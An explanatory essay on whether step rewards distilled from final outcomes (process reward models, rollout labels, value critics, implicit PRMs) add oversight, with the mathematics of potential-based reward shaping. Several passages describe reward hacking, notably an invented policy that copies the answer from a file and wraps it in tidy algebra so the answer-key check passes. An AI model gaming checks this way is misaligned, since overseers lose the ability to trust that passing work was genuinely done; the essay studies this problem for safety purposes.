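# Whether step rewards learned from final outcomes add oversight

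## Final verdicts, step rewards and the hope placed in supervising the process

A process reward model scores the intermediate steps of another model's work, such as the lines of a mathematical derivation or the commands that a coding agent runs. Developers use the scores to choose among several attempts at a task, to guide a search, and as rewards in reinforcement learning, which is training in which a model makes attempts and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. In 2022 and 2023, researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI built such models from human judgments of each step and argued that judging the steps could make AI systems safer. Many later process reward models are trained without human judgments of steps. Instead, a program checks the finished work, and an algorithm turns the results into scores for the steps that led there. It is a separate question whether these scores still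 make a system safer or only make it quicker to train.

### A solution and its single score

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) gives a short algebra problem that can represent multi-step work in general. The task is to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. A language model calls the numerator x, writes the denominator as 3x − 7, sets x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, cross-multiplies to get 5x = 2(3x − 7), and expands that to 5x = 6x − 14. The next line gives the correct answer, x = 14.

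Reinforcement learning treats this solution as a series of choices. The model being trained is called the policy. It assigns a probability to each possible next step, given the prefix, which is the problem plus the steps written so far. For example, after the line 5x = 2(3x − 7), a policy might give 90% of its probability to correct expansions and 10% to incorrect ones. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) counts each written line as one step. Other researchers define a step as a single token (a word or fragment of a word) or as a whole turn in which an agent calls a tool and reads the reply.

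When the solution is complete, an outcome judge scores it. For the fraction problem, the judge is an answer key that gives 1 for a final answer of 14 and 0 for anything else. For a program it may be a test suite, and for an essay it may be a human reader or an AI grader. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines the reward as zero at every point before the end and R(x, y) at the end, where x is the problem and y is the whole response. Training maximises the expected value of R(x, y). If the judge checks only the final answer, the lines before it affect the reward only through the answer they lead to.

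The trouble starts when that one number has to correct many choices. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the general shape of the update to the policy's parameters θ:

Δθ ∝ Ψₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The gradient term is the direction of change that makes step aₜ more probable after prefix sₜ. Ψₜ sets the size of the change and whether it makes the step more or less probable. The simplest methods have only a final score, so they use the same Ψ for every step of a solution.

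Suppose a policy writes four solutions to the fraction problem and one of them reaches 14. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, compares each solution's score with the group's average, here 0.25. Leaving aside a rescaling, every token of the successful solution gets +0.75 and every token of the other three gets −0.25. Say one of the failed solutions was correct until it expanded 2(3x − 7) as 6x − 7 and so arrived at x = 7. The update penalises its sensible opening line as heavily as the mistake. Over many attempts this misplaced penalty averages out, because sensible openings also appear in successful solutions, but those attempts take computing time. Working out which steps caused the final score is called credit assignment.

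Longer tasks make it harder to assign credit to individual steps. Zhang's survey of credit assignment for language models, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), puts a typical solution at about 500 tokens for grade-school problems and at 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. Agents that browse the web or repair software take between 10 and more than 100 turns; in one software-engineering setup they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If the run fails, a single wrong tool call at turn 3 draws the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it. Zhang counted 56 methods, published between January 2024 and July 2026, whose main contribution is a new way of assigning credit in such training. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026), an October paper on long tasks, still calls the conversion of sparse final outcomes into reliable credit for individual actions "a central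 challenge".

### Two reward models and three sources of labels

A step reward is a score given to one intermediate step during training, usually by a learned model. One kind of learned model, an outcome reward model (ORM), learns to predict the outcome judge's score for a finished response. Another, a process reward model (PRM), scores each step.

Outcome reward models (ORMs) and process reward models (PRMs) can produce similar output. An ORM often outputs a score at every token, and in the experiments of Uesato and colleagues, both kinds of model scored every step and differed only in their training labels. The ORM's label for each step recorded whether the complete solution reached the reference answer, while the PRM's recorded whether the steps so far were correct. Lambert points out that an ORM's training labels don't capture reasoning errors, because they depend only on the final answer.

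So the thing to ask about any step score is where its labels came from. There are three main sources:

- A human reads the step and grades it. Lightman and colleagues had labellers mark each line of a solution positive, negative or neutral.
- An AI reads the step and grades it. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, had a large language model check every step in a set of 860,000 solutions.
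- Nobody reads the step. The outcome judge scores finished work, and an algorithm carries the verdict back, usually by having a model complete the solution several times from that step onwards and counting how often the answer comes out right. Each such completion is a rollout.

An outcome-distilled PRM is one whose labels all come from the outcome judge's verdicts on finished work. This is the kind of PRM whose value as oversight is in doubt.

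Surveys tend to classify step labels by how they are produced. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts them into human, automated and semi-automated. This is useful for budgeting, but it puts formal proof tools, which check the logic of a step, in the same class as methods that check only final answers. For oversight, it matters more whether a person or a program examined the step.

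Human step grades are not entirely independent of final outcomes either. Lightman and colleagues gave their labellers the correct final answer, and Uesato and colleagues gave theirs a full reference solution. Uesato and colleagues observed that a person grading a step may be deferring to the final outcome. Still, a labeller who knows that the answer is 14 can reject a bad line in a solution that ends in 14, which is impossible when checking only against an answer key.

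### Why supervising the process looked safer

Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, published in April 2022, is an influential statement of the safety case for supervising the process. Ought was then building Elicit, an AI research assistant, and credited the main ideas to the researchers Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato. It argued that what people want over the long run is hard to write down. Nobody can specify an objective like "cause no side effects that we would dislike if we understood them", so designers use measures that do not fully separate what looks good from what is good. The more capable the system, the more effort goes into raising the measure. If tampering with a sensor or corrupting an institution raises it more easily than honest work does, Ought expected that a system trained on outcomes would eventually do that. This kind of failure is called reward hacking, which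 means getting a high reward in a way that the designer would reject if they understood it.

The proposed remedy was to stop grading by results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, without having seen many similar telescopes succeed. Ought wanted AI systems to earn trust in the same way, through steps that people can understand and supervise one at a time. In its example, a business adviser trained on outcomes learns from returns and favours whatever looks good in hindsight. A process-based adviser instead imitates decisions that look good in foresight to a human supervisor who has examined them with AI tools. Because measured returns are not part of its training signal, training does not reward it for faking them. Supervising the process was also attractive for work such as forecasting over decades, where outcomes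 arrive too late to train on.

Readers of the forum version were not all persuaded. One commenter thought that a system optimised for a known outcome might be easier to predict than an equally capable one made of thousands of hand-written lines, and that scarce human supervision might do more good in specifying the outcome better. The term itself also caused confusion. The author of *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, a forum post from July 2023, admits to having misread it until a 7,000-word exchange of comments with Holden Karnofsky, who had taken up the idea, cleared the matter up. (MONA is a later name for a version in which an overseer approves actions without waiting for their consequences.)

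Ought defines supervising outcomes as optimising the parts of a system on an overall feedback signal. Its example is MuZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi without human games. MuZero contains a network that estimates the value of each position, which is something like a score for every step. Ought still classed it as outcome-based because every part of it serves to predict and maximise reward. By that standard, training step scores to predict the final verdict is outcome supervision, no matter how small the steps are.

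OpenAI adopted the safety claim a year later in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which said that rewarding each correct step trains a model to produce reasoning "endorsed by humans", whereas rewarding outcomes may reinforce an unaligned process. In the accompanying paper, Lightman and colleagues called process supervision "inherently safer" and cited Ought's post in support. They also found that it gave more accurate results in mathematics, so using it for safety would not reduce performance there. They left open whether this would hold in other fields.

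The claim went further than the experiment behind it. Lightman and colleagues trained reward models and used them to pick the best of many solutions, but they did no reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions, so they never observed how step rewards affect a policy. They attributed the better accuracy to credit assignment, since a human label shows where a wrong solution went wrong. The data are consistent with this. To get more from each label, the team mostly showed labellers convincing solutions with wrong final answers, and only about 14% of the solutions in the full dataset ended correctly. An answer key alone could have marked the other 86% as wrong, so for those solutions the human labels mainly added the location of the mistake. The claim was plausible as a claim about safety because a person had read each labelled line and could object to it, whatever the final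 answer.

### How the labels went back to outcomes

Having people check each step of a solution takes a lot of work. Uesato and colleagues obtained usable annotations for 1,560 solutions. Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 step labels and kept about 800,000 of them, covering 75,000 solutions. Before the main phase of Lightman's study, each labeller had to match the researchers' judgments on at least 75% of 30 test questions. And these were school and competition problems, where competent graders exist and a mistake is usually plain once someone points it out.

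Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, identified this cost as the obstacle and removed it by redefining a good step. They defined a step's quality as "its potential to deduce the correct answer", which a computer can estimate from rollouts and an answer key. They labelled the steps of about 440,000 solutions this way without human annotators. They acknowledged that the definition lets in some noise but still called the result a process reward model.

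That usage stuck, and Lambert recommends the name PRM for any model whose training loss uses a label per step, even where the labels come from rollouts and outcome data. This is reasonable for engineers, who need to know a model's inputs and outputs, but it means a model can be called a process reward model even if nobody judged the process. When Zhang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team built their own PRMs, they noticed that rollout labels estimate a solution's future prospects, whereas a PRM is supposed to verify the step already taken. More recently, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) calls rollout estimates "anchored to the final target", and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) observes that such methods still need the true final answers.

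Ought partly anticipated this in a 2022 post that described outcome-based training as an attractor. In its account, a team starts with parts that each have a clear meaning, tracks one overall measure, and adjusts the parts until the measure improves. By then, nobody can interpret the parts in isolation.

### Added oversight

A step reward adds oversight if it correctly penalises behaviour that the outcome judge would have accepted. A score that penalises good solutions at random also departs from the judge's verdict, but it adds no oversight. Credit assignment is different from oversight because it starts from the judge's verdict and finds the steps responsible for it.

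Two invented solutions to the fraction problem show the difference. In the first, the policy expands 2(3x − 7) as 6x − 7 and ends at x = 7. This solution fails the answer-key check, and a step score that singles out the bad expansion helps the policy learn faster from a failure the check already caught. In the second, the policy finds a file that holds the answer, copies out 14, and writes tidy algebra around it. This solution passes the check. A person who saw the policy open the file would mark that step down, which would add oversight. A score based on rollouts would probably be very high for the same step, since nearly every continuation from it ends in 14.

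Much of the technical literature does not claim that step rewards learned from final outcomes add oversight. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) says that a range of step-level methods mainly improve how "externally provided rewards are redistributed across a trajectory", where a trajectory is the whole run of steps.

Not every case is as clear as the copied answer. Suppose a policy writes 6x + 14 by mistake, then makes a second sign error that cancels the first and reaches 14. This solution also matches the answer key. But most continuations from the faulty line would end at −14, so a step score learned entirely from final answers might be low there, revealing an error that the verdict on this solution did not. It is therefore not obvious in advance whether step rewards learned only from final verdicts can give a policy information about its designer's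 intentions that the verdicts did not, or whether they only spread the same verdicts over the steps so that learning goes faster.

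## What a step score trained on outcomes measures

A partial solution has no final answer to check against an answer key, but a model trained on answer-key grades for finished solutions can still score it. With enough data, the score approaches the value function, which is the average grade over all the ways a particular policy might finish the solution. Three quite different training methods produce this function or something close to it.

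### From final verdicts to expected verdicts

Let s be a prefix, a the next step, and R the outcome judge's score for the finished work. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, use the standard definitions from reinforcement learning. For a policy π:

Q(s, a) = the expected R if the next step is a and π writes the rest

V(s) = the average of Q(s, a) over the steps that π might take at s

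The advantage of a step, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much the step raises or lowers the expected verdict.

In the earlier fraction problem, the policy might expand the bracket in 5x = 2(3x − 7) correctly 90% of the time and then reach 14 in 80% of its continuations. The other 10% of the time, it might expand the bracket wrongly and then reach 14 in only 10% of them. With these made-up numbers, the value of the prefix ending at that line is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. The correct expansion has an advantage of 0.8 − 0.73 = 0.07, and the wrong one has an advantage of 0.1 − 0.73 = −0.63. Adding a step to a prefix makes a longer prefix, so Q(s, a) is the value of that longer prefix. One model that scores prefixes can therefore supply the value, Q and the advantage.

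Suppose the training data contain n solutions that begin with the same prefix and then diverge, with final verdicts y₁ to yₙ. A model that sees only the prefix must give them all the same score, v. If training minimises squared error, the loss is Σ(v − yᵢ)². Its derivative, 2Σ(v − yᵢ), is zero when v equals the mean of the verdicts. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023) prove this in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* for models that learn from the final verdict at every step, and conclude that such training "essentially acts as a value model".

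Cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no labels, is minimized at the same v. If the judge accepted k of the n solutions, the loss is −k log v − (n − k) log(1 − v). Setting the derivative to zero gives k/v = (n − k)/(1 − v), so v = k/n. As n grows, k/n approaches the probability that the policy that wrote the solutions will succeed from that prefix.

In practice n is usually 1. Pan and colleagues note that the number of possible prefixes grows exponentially with length, so a long prefix rarely occurs twice. The model is trained on it once, with a label of 0 or 1, and gets near the average only by treating similar prefixes alike. The result also depends on having prefixes in the training data, so an ORM trained only on finished solutions may score partial ones unreliably.

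### Labels from rollouts

One way to get better labels is to estimate the value of each prefix directly from rollouts, as in *Math-Shepherd*. Wang and colleagues ran eight rollouts from the end of each step, using a language model that they called the completer. Researchers call this Monte Carlo estimation, which means estimating an average by random sampling. The results give two possible labels for the step:

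- The soft label is the fraction of rollouts that reach the correct answer.
- The hard label is 1 if at least one rollout reaches the correct answer, and 0 otherwise.

Here is how the labels might look for three prefixes of the fraction problem. The rollout counts are invented.

| Last line of the prefix | Answers in 8 rollouts | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x = 2(3x − 7) | 14 six times, 7 twice | 0.75 | 1 |
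| 5x = 6x − 14 | 14 eight times | 1.00 | 1 |
| 5x = 6x − 7 | 7 seven times, 14 once | 0.125 | 1 |

The line 5x = 6x − 7 is wrong, but one rollout went back and repaired it, so the line gets the same hard label as the correct expansion. If a rollout succeeds with probability q, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. For q = 5%, this is 19% with 4 rollouts, 34% with 8 and 96% with 64. Setlur and colleagues give the same formula for a "best-of-K" policy, which makes K attempts and keeps a correct one if there is one. A model fitted to hard labels therefore also learns a value function, but for a stronger policy than the completer. Wang and colleagues saw this effect when they compared hard labels with 160 steps they had marked by hand. The labels' accuracy reached 86% with 4 rollouts and fell as they added more.

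Soft labels get closer to the completer's true value as N rises, but eight rollouts give only a rough estimate. If the true value is 0.5, the label has a standard deviation of about 0.18. *SCAN* (2025) describes the noise as considerable and proposes a way to train on such labels despite their errors.

In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) reduced the computation needed by looking only for the first error. Their algorithm takes a solution with a wrong answer, cuts it in the middle and runs eight rollouts from that point. If any succeeds, the algorithm assumes that the first half is sound and searches the second half; otherwise it searches the first half. For a solution of 16 steps this takes about 4 rounds and 32 rollouts, whereas labelling every step takes 128. The algorithm also stores rollouts for reuse,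 and it produced 15 million labels with the computation that step-by-step labelling needed for 200,000. The search works only if no rollout recovers from an error and at least one succeeds from every sound prefix. Luo and colleagues state this assumption, and to reduce violations they removed questions that were very easy or very hard for the model.

The teams disagree about which label is better. Luo and colleagues found that a PRM trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of steps correctly on a small test set, compared with 63.3% for hard labels. Wang and colleagues saw no substantial difference in how well the resulting models picked out correct solutions. Zhang and colleagues also saw little difference until they kept only the solutions for which the rollouts and an AI judge agreed on where the error was. Hard labels then did much better. Their explanation is that a soft label below 1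 on a correct step blurs the line between correct and incorrect steps. That objection is fair if the label is supposed to measure correctness, but a label that estimates value should be below 1 whenever the policy may still fail.

### Value heads and critics

Running eight rollouts from each of ten steps means generating 80 extra continuations per solution. Yu and colleagues avoided this by sampling complete solutions, checking each final answer, and giving every prefix of a solution the same label as its final answer. They added a linear layer, known as a value head, to a language model so that it output a number as well as text, and trained it with squared error.

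Each prefix then has only one rollout behind its label, the rest of the solution it came from. This label is noisier than an average of eight, but the model trains on many more prefixes for the same amount of computing. Setlur and colleagues tested how to split a sampling budget between collecting more solutions and running more rollouts per prefix. More solutions gave better results when the budget was small, and more rollouts per prefix did when it was larger.

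Yu and colleagues used their value model to guide a search on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four given numbers to make 24. The language model alone solved 11% of the puzzles when it always took the most probable continuation. When the value model chose which partial solutions to continue, from 20 candidates per step, it solved 78.7%. Scores learned only from final outcomes can therefore be very useful for predicting which partial solutions will succeed. Yu and colleagues argue that such predictions help a search more than knowing whether the steps so far are correct.

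Many reinforcement learning algorithms contain a similar model. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which developers have widely used to train language models, trains a network called the critic alongside the policy. The critic learns to predict the reward that followed each prefix in the policy's recent attempts. If the only reward is the judge's final score, the critic is an outcome predictor and estimates V(s) for the current policy. Many implementations mix the critic's own estimates for later prefixes into its training targets. This reduces noise and can add some bias, but the critic is still trained to estimate V(s).

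The algorithm then estimates each step's advantage by comparing the critic's predictions with what happened. So a training run with a critic already turns final outcomes into credit for each step, though few people would call the critic a process reward model (PRM). The critic keeps learning as the policy changes, whereas developers often train a PRM once and then leave it fixed.

### Step scores from a likelihood ratio

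Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, obtain step scores without rollouts or a value head. They call the result an implicit PRM. It uses two language models that start out identical: a reference model π_ref, which does not change, and a copy π_θ, which they train. The reward for a finished response y is

r(y) = β log [π_θ(y) / π_ref(y)]

where β is a positive constant. Training changes π_θ so that r(y) becomes high for responses with correct answers and low for the others. Several existing loss functions can do this, including cross-entropy and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses. Up to this point the method is ordinary ORM training, with an unusual formula for the reward.

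A language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for the tokens. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so each token contributes its own term to r(y). Adding up the terms for the first t tokens gives a score for the prefix:

qₜ = Σ β log [π_θ(yᵢ | y₁…yᵢ₋₁) / π_ref(yᵢ | y₁…yᵢ₋₁)], for i = 1 to t

The reward for a step is the change in q from the beginning of the step to its end.

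To see what qₜ measures, write p for the prefix and c for a continuation that completes the response. Dividing the definition of r by β and taking exponentials gives

exp(r(y)/β) = [π_θ(p) / π_ref(p)] × [π_θ(c | p) / π_ref(c | p)]

Now average this over continuations that the reference model might write. The first factor does not depend on c. The average of the second factor is

Σ π_ref(c | p) × [π_θ(c | p) / π_ref(c | p)] = Σ π_θ(c | p) = 1

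because the probabilities of all continuations add up to 1. Only the first factor remains, and by the definition of qₜ it equals exp(qₜ/β). Therefore

qₜ = β log E[exp(r(y)/β)]

where the average runs over the reference model's continuations of the prefix. Without running a single rollout, the sum of token terms gives a kind of average of the final reward over all of them.

Yuan and colleagues prove that qₜ always lies between the mean reward and the highest reward of the continuations. It approaches the mean when β is very large and the maximum when β is very small, so a small β makes the score behave more like a hard label. In an invented example where half of the continuations have a reward of 1 and half have a reward of 0, the mean is 0.5, but qₜ is about 0.97 with β = 0.05, the setting in the experiments.

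The formula also holds for any two language models, even badly trained ones, because it averages the ORM's own reward and does not include the judge's verdicts. How well qₜ reflects those verdicts therefore depends entirely on how well r(y) does. Because q₀ is zero for every problem, the score also cannot distinguish harder problems from easier ones before the first step.

Yuan and colleagues trained their models on about 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each. They tested each model by having it pick the best of 4, 16 or 64 solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Three different language models wrote the solutions, which made nine test settings. Average accuracy was 50.4% with DPO and 48.4% with cross-entropy, against 47.8% for the team's own version of Math-Shepherd. A variant with a different loss function, KTO, reached 45.7%. The untrained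 reference model averaged 45.8% when its own token probabilities served as the scores.

According to the abstract, the implicit PRM beat the baseline "using less than 1/38 of the training data", but the experiments compare computation. Although both methods started from the same problems and solutions, the Math-Shepherd version used 38.8 times as much computation as the cross-entropy version to collect rollouts and train on them. The cross-entropy version was only 0.6 percentage points more accurate, so the saving in computation is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

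The team also trained the finished DPO model further on step labels from their Math-Shepherd version. The nine results average 50.4% without the extra labels and 50.1% with them. This makes sense if both methods extract the same information, since the extra labels came from the same kind of final-answer check. The experiment did not include labels from people who had read the steps. Yuan and colleagues warn against concluding that step labels are generally unhelpful, because their labels were noisy and a different training method might have used them better.

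### Value and correctness

Whether a step is correct depends on the step and what came before it, while its value also depends on what a particular policy is likely to do next. This difference affects how to combine step scores into one score for a whole solution. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, it is reasonable to multiply the scores or take the lowest. If each score is a value, the last one already takes the whole solution into account. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for PRMs trained on rollout labels, while multiplying or taking the minimum worked better for PRMs trained on human or AI judgments of the steps. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) accordingly divides PRMs by whether their labels represent value or correctness.

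Often the two agree, because mistakes tend to lead to wrong answers. They come apart in several ordinary situations.

**A valid step can get a low score if the policy usually fails after it.** Suppose the policy squares both sides of x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 and clears the fractions to get 25x² = 4(3x − 7)². The algebra is valid and leads to 11x² − 168x + 196 = 0, which has the solutions 14 and 14/11, but only 14 satisfies the original equation. A policy that is bad at quadratics, or forgets to check its solutions, will usually fail from here. The step would then get a low label from rollouts even though a correctness label would be positive. The low score is useful for guiding this policy, but it isn't evidence of an error.

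**A wrong step can be harmless if the policy goes on to correct it.** Modern reasoning models often notice a mistake and go back. If they do so reliably, a wrong step has a high value, and rollouts will label it as good. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as a weakness of rollout labels for long reasoning. The paper also reports tests of existing PRMs on solutions with correct final answers. The PRM released with Math-Shepherd classified 79% of the solutions with no wrong steps as correct, but only 27% of those that contained a mistake and its correction. One plausible reason is that this PRM was trained on solutions in which a mistake usually led to a wrong final answer. Its low scores would then have been reasonable estimates of value for the older policies, but poor ones for policies that correct themselves.

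**A step that makes no progress can have a high score.** If a policy has a 90% chance of success and begins by accurately restating the question, its chance is still 90% afterwards, so the step's value is 0.9 and its advantage is zero. Setlur and colleagues use this case to argue that a step reward should measure the advantage, because a step's value includes the chance of success the policy already had.

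**The same step can have different values under a weak and a strong policy.** Suppose a policy succeeds 10% of the time after step A and 30% of the time after step B. A stronger policy could make several attempts from each step and keep a correct one. The best-of-K formula gives the value of each step under that stronger policy.

| Policy that finishes the work | Value after A | Value after B | Difference |
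|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Best of 4 attempts | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Best of 32 attempts | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The strongest policy almost always succeeds whichever step is taken, so its values barely distinguish A from B. A policy that always failed would not distinguish them either. Setlur and colleagues call the policy that defines these values the prover policy, and the choice of prover affects how quickly another policy can learn from the scores. Real labels also depend on which model is used as the completer. Yang and colleagues used two models as completers for the same 1,000 solutions, and the hard labels agreed on only 79% of the steps, with lower agreement for longer solutions.

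### Two layers of error

A step score can be wrong about the judge's verdict, and the verdict can be wrong about the work. Let the merit of a prefix be the average score that its continuations would get from a designer who fully understood them. Then

score − merit = (score − V) + (V − merit)

The first bracket is the prediction error and the second is the judge's error.

Prediction error comes from few rollouts, a completer that behaves differently from the policy, and imperfect learning. It can also grow during training. Pan and colleagues point out that as the policy changes, its prefixes become less like those the reward model learned from, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Wang and colleagues may have seen this on a set of 500 competition problems. Before reinforcement learning, choosing the solution with the highest Math-Shepherd score gave 37.3% accuracy, and a majority vote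 among the solutions gave 35.1%. After the policy had trained on step rewards from Math-Shepherd, the majority vote gave 42.3%, and choosing by Math-Shepherd score gave only 41.1%. They thought the original reward model was no longer good enough for the stronger policy.

Even a step score that predicts outcomes perfectly includes the judge's errors. Zhang and colleagues had people check solutions with correct final answers on four sets of mathematics problems. A substantial share contained faulty steps, and the share was larger on harder problems. Grading with an answer key marks all of these solutions correct. It also marks faulty rollouts correct when their final answers are right, which introduces errors into the labels for earlier steps.

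Suppose 50 of 100 continuations from some prefix pass the check, but 10 of those 50 pass only because the policy copied the answer from a file. The value is 0.5 and the merit is 0.4. Running more rollouts will bring the score closer to 0.5, which is still 0.1 too high. Better data and larger reward models can reduce the prediction error but not the judge's error.

The two errors can also partly cancel, as they might for the solution that reached 14 through two sign errors. If a PRM gives that finished solution a low score because such algebra usually fails, it mispredicts the judge's verdict, but its score is closer than the verdict to what the work deserves.

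## When intermediate rewards leave the goal unchanged

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described training a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. It earned more reward on each circle because part of the circle led towards the goal. Step scores learned from final verdicts could misdirect a language model's training in a similar way if a developer adds them to the reward. This depends on how the developer turns the scores into rewards, and a mathematical theory from the 1990s describes which added rewards are harmless.

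In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on that theory, Klassen (2016) reduces the bicycle problem to a row of four positions and a goal. Each move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. If each move to the right also earns a bonus of 3, a step right gains 2 and a step left loses 1. Going back and forth then gains 1 each time, so with no time limit it earns more than going to the goal. Taking the bonus back when the bicycle retreats fixes this. If the positions are numbered 0, 3, 6 and 9, and each move's bonus is the change in number, a step right still earns the extra 3 but a step left loses an extra 3. Going back and forth now loses 2 each time, as it did without a bonus.

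### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this remedy works in general. Their setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, probabilities for the next state, a reward R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives t steps later counts for γᵗ times as much, so γ = 1 means that delay makes no difference. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state. Researchers call it the potential. The added reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

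F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem is that a policy is optimal for the reward R + F exactly when it is optimal for R alone. A Φ that is a poor guide to the task can slow learning, but it can't change which policies are optimal.

The proof adds up the discounted shaping rewards over one run through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

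The potential of each state between the first and the last is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so it cancels, making this a telescoping sum. Of the two terms that remain, Φ(s₀) depends only on where the run began, which the policy does not control. The other, γⁿΦ(sₙ), is zero if the potential is zero wherever a run ends. In runs that never end, it goes to zero if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. In both cases the shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies, including which are best, stays the same.

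Starting the same sum from a later state gives Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s) and V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s), where primes mark values under the shaped reward. These identities hold for every policy, as Klassen points out, so a policy that is nearly optimal for the shaped reward is nearly optimal for the original one. The advantage Q − V does not change, because Φ(s) cancels. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Evan Porteus with a similar result in 1975.

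Ng and colleagues' theory also suggests a good choice for the potential Φ, which is the value function of the optimal policy. With this choice, the shaped value of every state is zero, and the learner can recognise a good action from its immediate reward. An outcome-distilled PRM is a natural candidate for Φ because it estimates a value function. In the earlier invented numbers for the fraction problem, the line 5x = 2(3x − 7) has a value of 0.73, the correct expansion leads to a prefix worth 0.8, and the wrong one leads to a prefix worth 0.1. With γ = 1 and a potential of zero at the end, a solution that expands correctly and reaches 14 receives 0.07 for the expansion and 0.2 over the rest, for a total of 0.27. A solution that expands wrongly, notices the mistake and still reaches 14 loses 0.63 and then gains 0.9, for the same total. The step rewards penalise the mistake when it happens,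 but later rewards fully offset the penalty if the solution still reaches 14.

### What the converse rules out

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If F does not have the potential-based form, then there are some transition probabilities and some reward R for which no policy that is optimal for R + F is optimal for R. This is a warning to a designer who knows nothing about the environment, but it does not imply that a particular bonus does harm in a particular task. In Klassen's row of positions, a bonus of 0.5 for each step right is not potential-based, since going back and forth earns it repeatedly. But each round trip would still lose 1.5, so riding straight to the goal would remain the best policy. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* also state that the converse assumes freedom to choose the transitions.

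The original proof requires every transition to be possible, including jumps between distant parts of a maze. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, removed most of this requirement. They require only that, whenever two different states could come next, separate actions could lead to them. Under this condition, potential-based shaping is still the only addition that preserves the optimal policies for every reward and every environment that fits the known transitions. They compare potential-based shaping to gravity, where the energy needed to move an object depends on where it starts and stops, not the route.

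A designer who knows the environment can change the reward in more ways without affecting an optimiser. Skalse and Abate (2022) define several such changes in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that, in a fixed environment, two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by potential shaping, multiplication by a positive constant, and what Skalse and Abate call S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward. When a language model adds a token to its text, there is only one possible result, so redistribution cannot change the reward. It matters for agents whose tools can return different replies to the same command.

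More reward changes are possible if only the best policies have to stay the best. Suppose an essay grader gives 0, 0.5 or 1, and a designer raises the middle grade to 0.9. A policy that always earns 1 is still the best. But a policy that always earns the middle grade now averages 0.9 instead of 0.5, so it overtakes one that averages 0.6 by earning 1 on 60% of essays and 0 on the rest. Training a language model rarely produces the best possible policy, so a guarantee about the whole ranking is more useful in practice than a guarantee about the optimum. Potential shaping preserves the whole ranking. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a reward change is potential shaping if and only if it shifts the return of every run from a given starting state by the same constant.

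### Shaping and starting guesses

Some learning algorithms get the same effect from better initial estimates. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved this for Q-learning, which stores an estimate of Q for every state and action in a table. After each step, the algorithm moves the relevant entry towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the highest estimate for the next state.

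Wiewiora compared two learners. The first starts with a table Q₀(s, a) and receives shaping rewards. The second receives only the original reward r, but its table starts at Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). For the first step that either learner takes, the errors that drive their updates are

first learner: r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q₀(s′, a′) − Q₀(s, a)

second learner: r + γ max [Q₀(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s)]

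These are the same number, because Φ(s′) does not depend on the action a′ and can move outside the maximum. Both tables therefore change by the same amount. The argument repeats at every later step, so if the learners have the same experiences, their tables always differ by exactly Φ(s). That difference is the same for every action in a state, so it does not affect a learner that chooses by comparing actions. Wiewiora calls this way of choosing an advantage-based policy. Most common rules are of this kind, including always taking the action with the highest estimate, or usually taking it but sometimes choosing at random.

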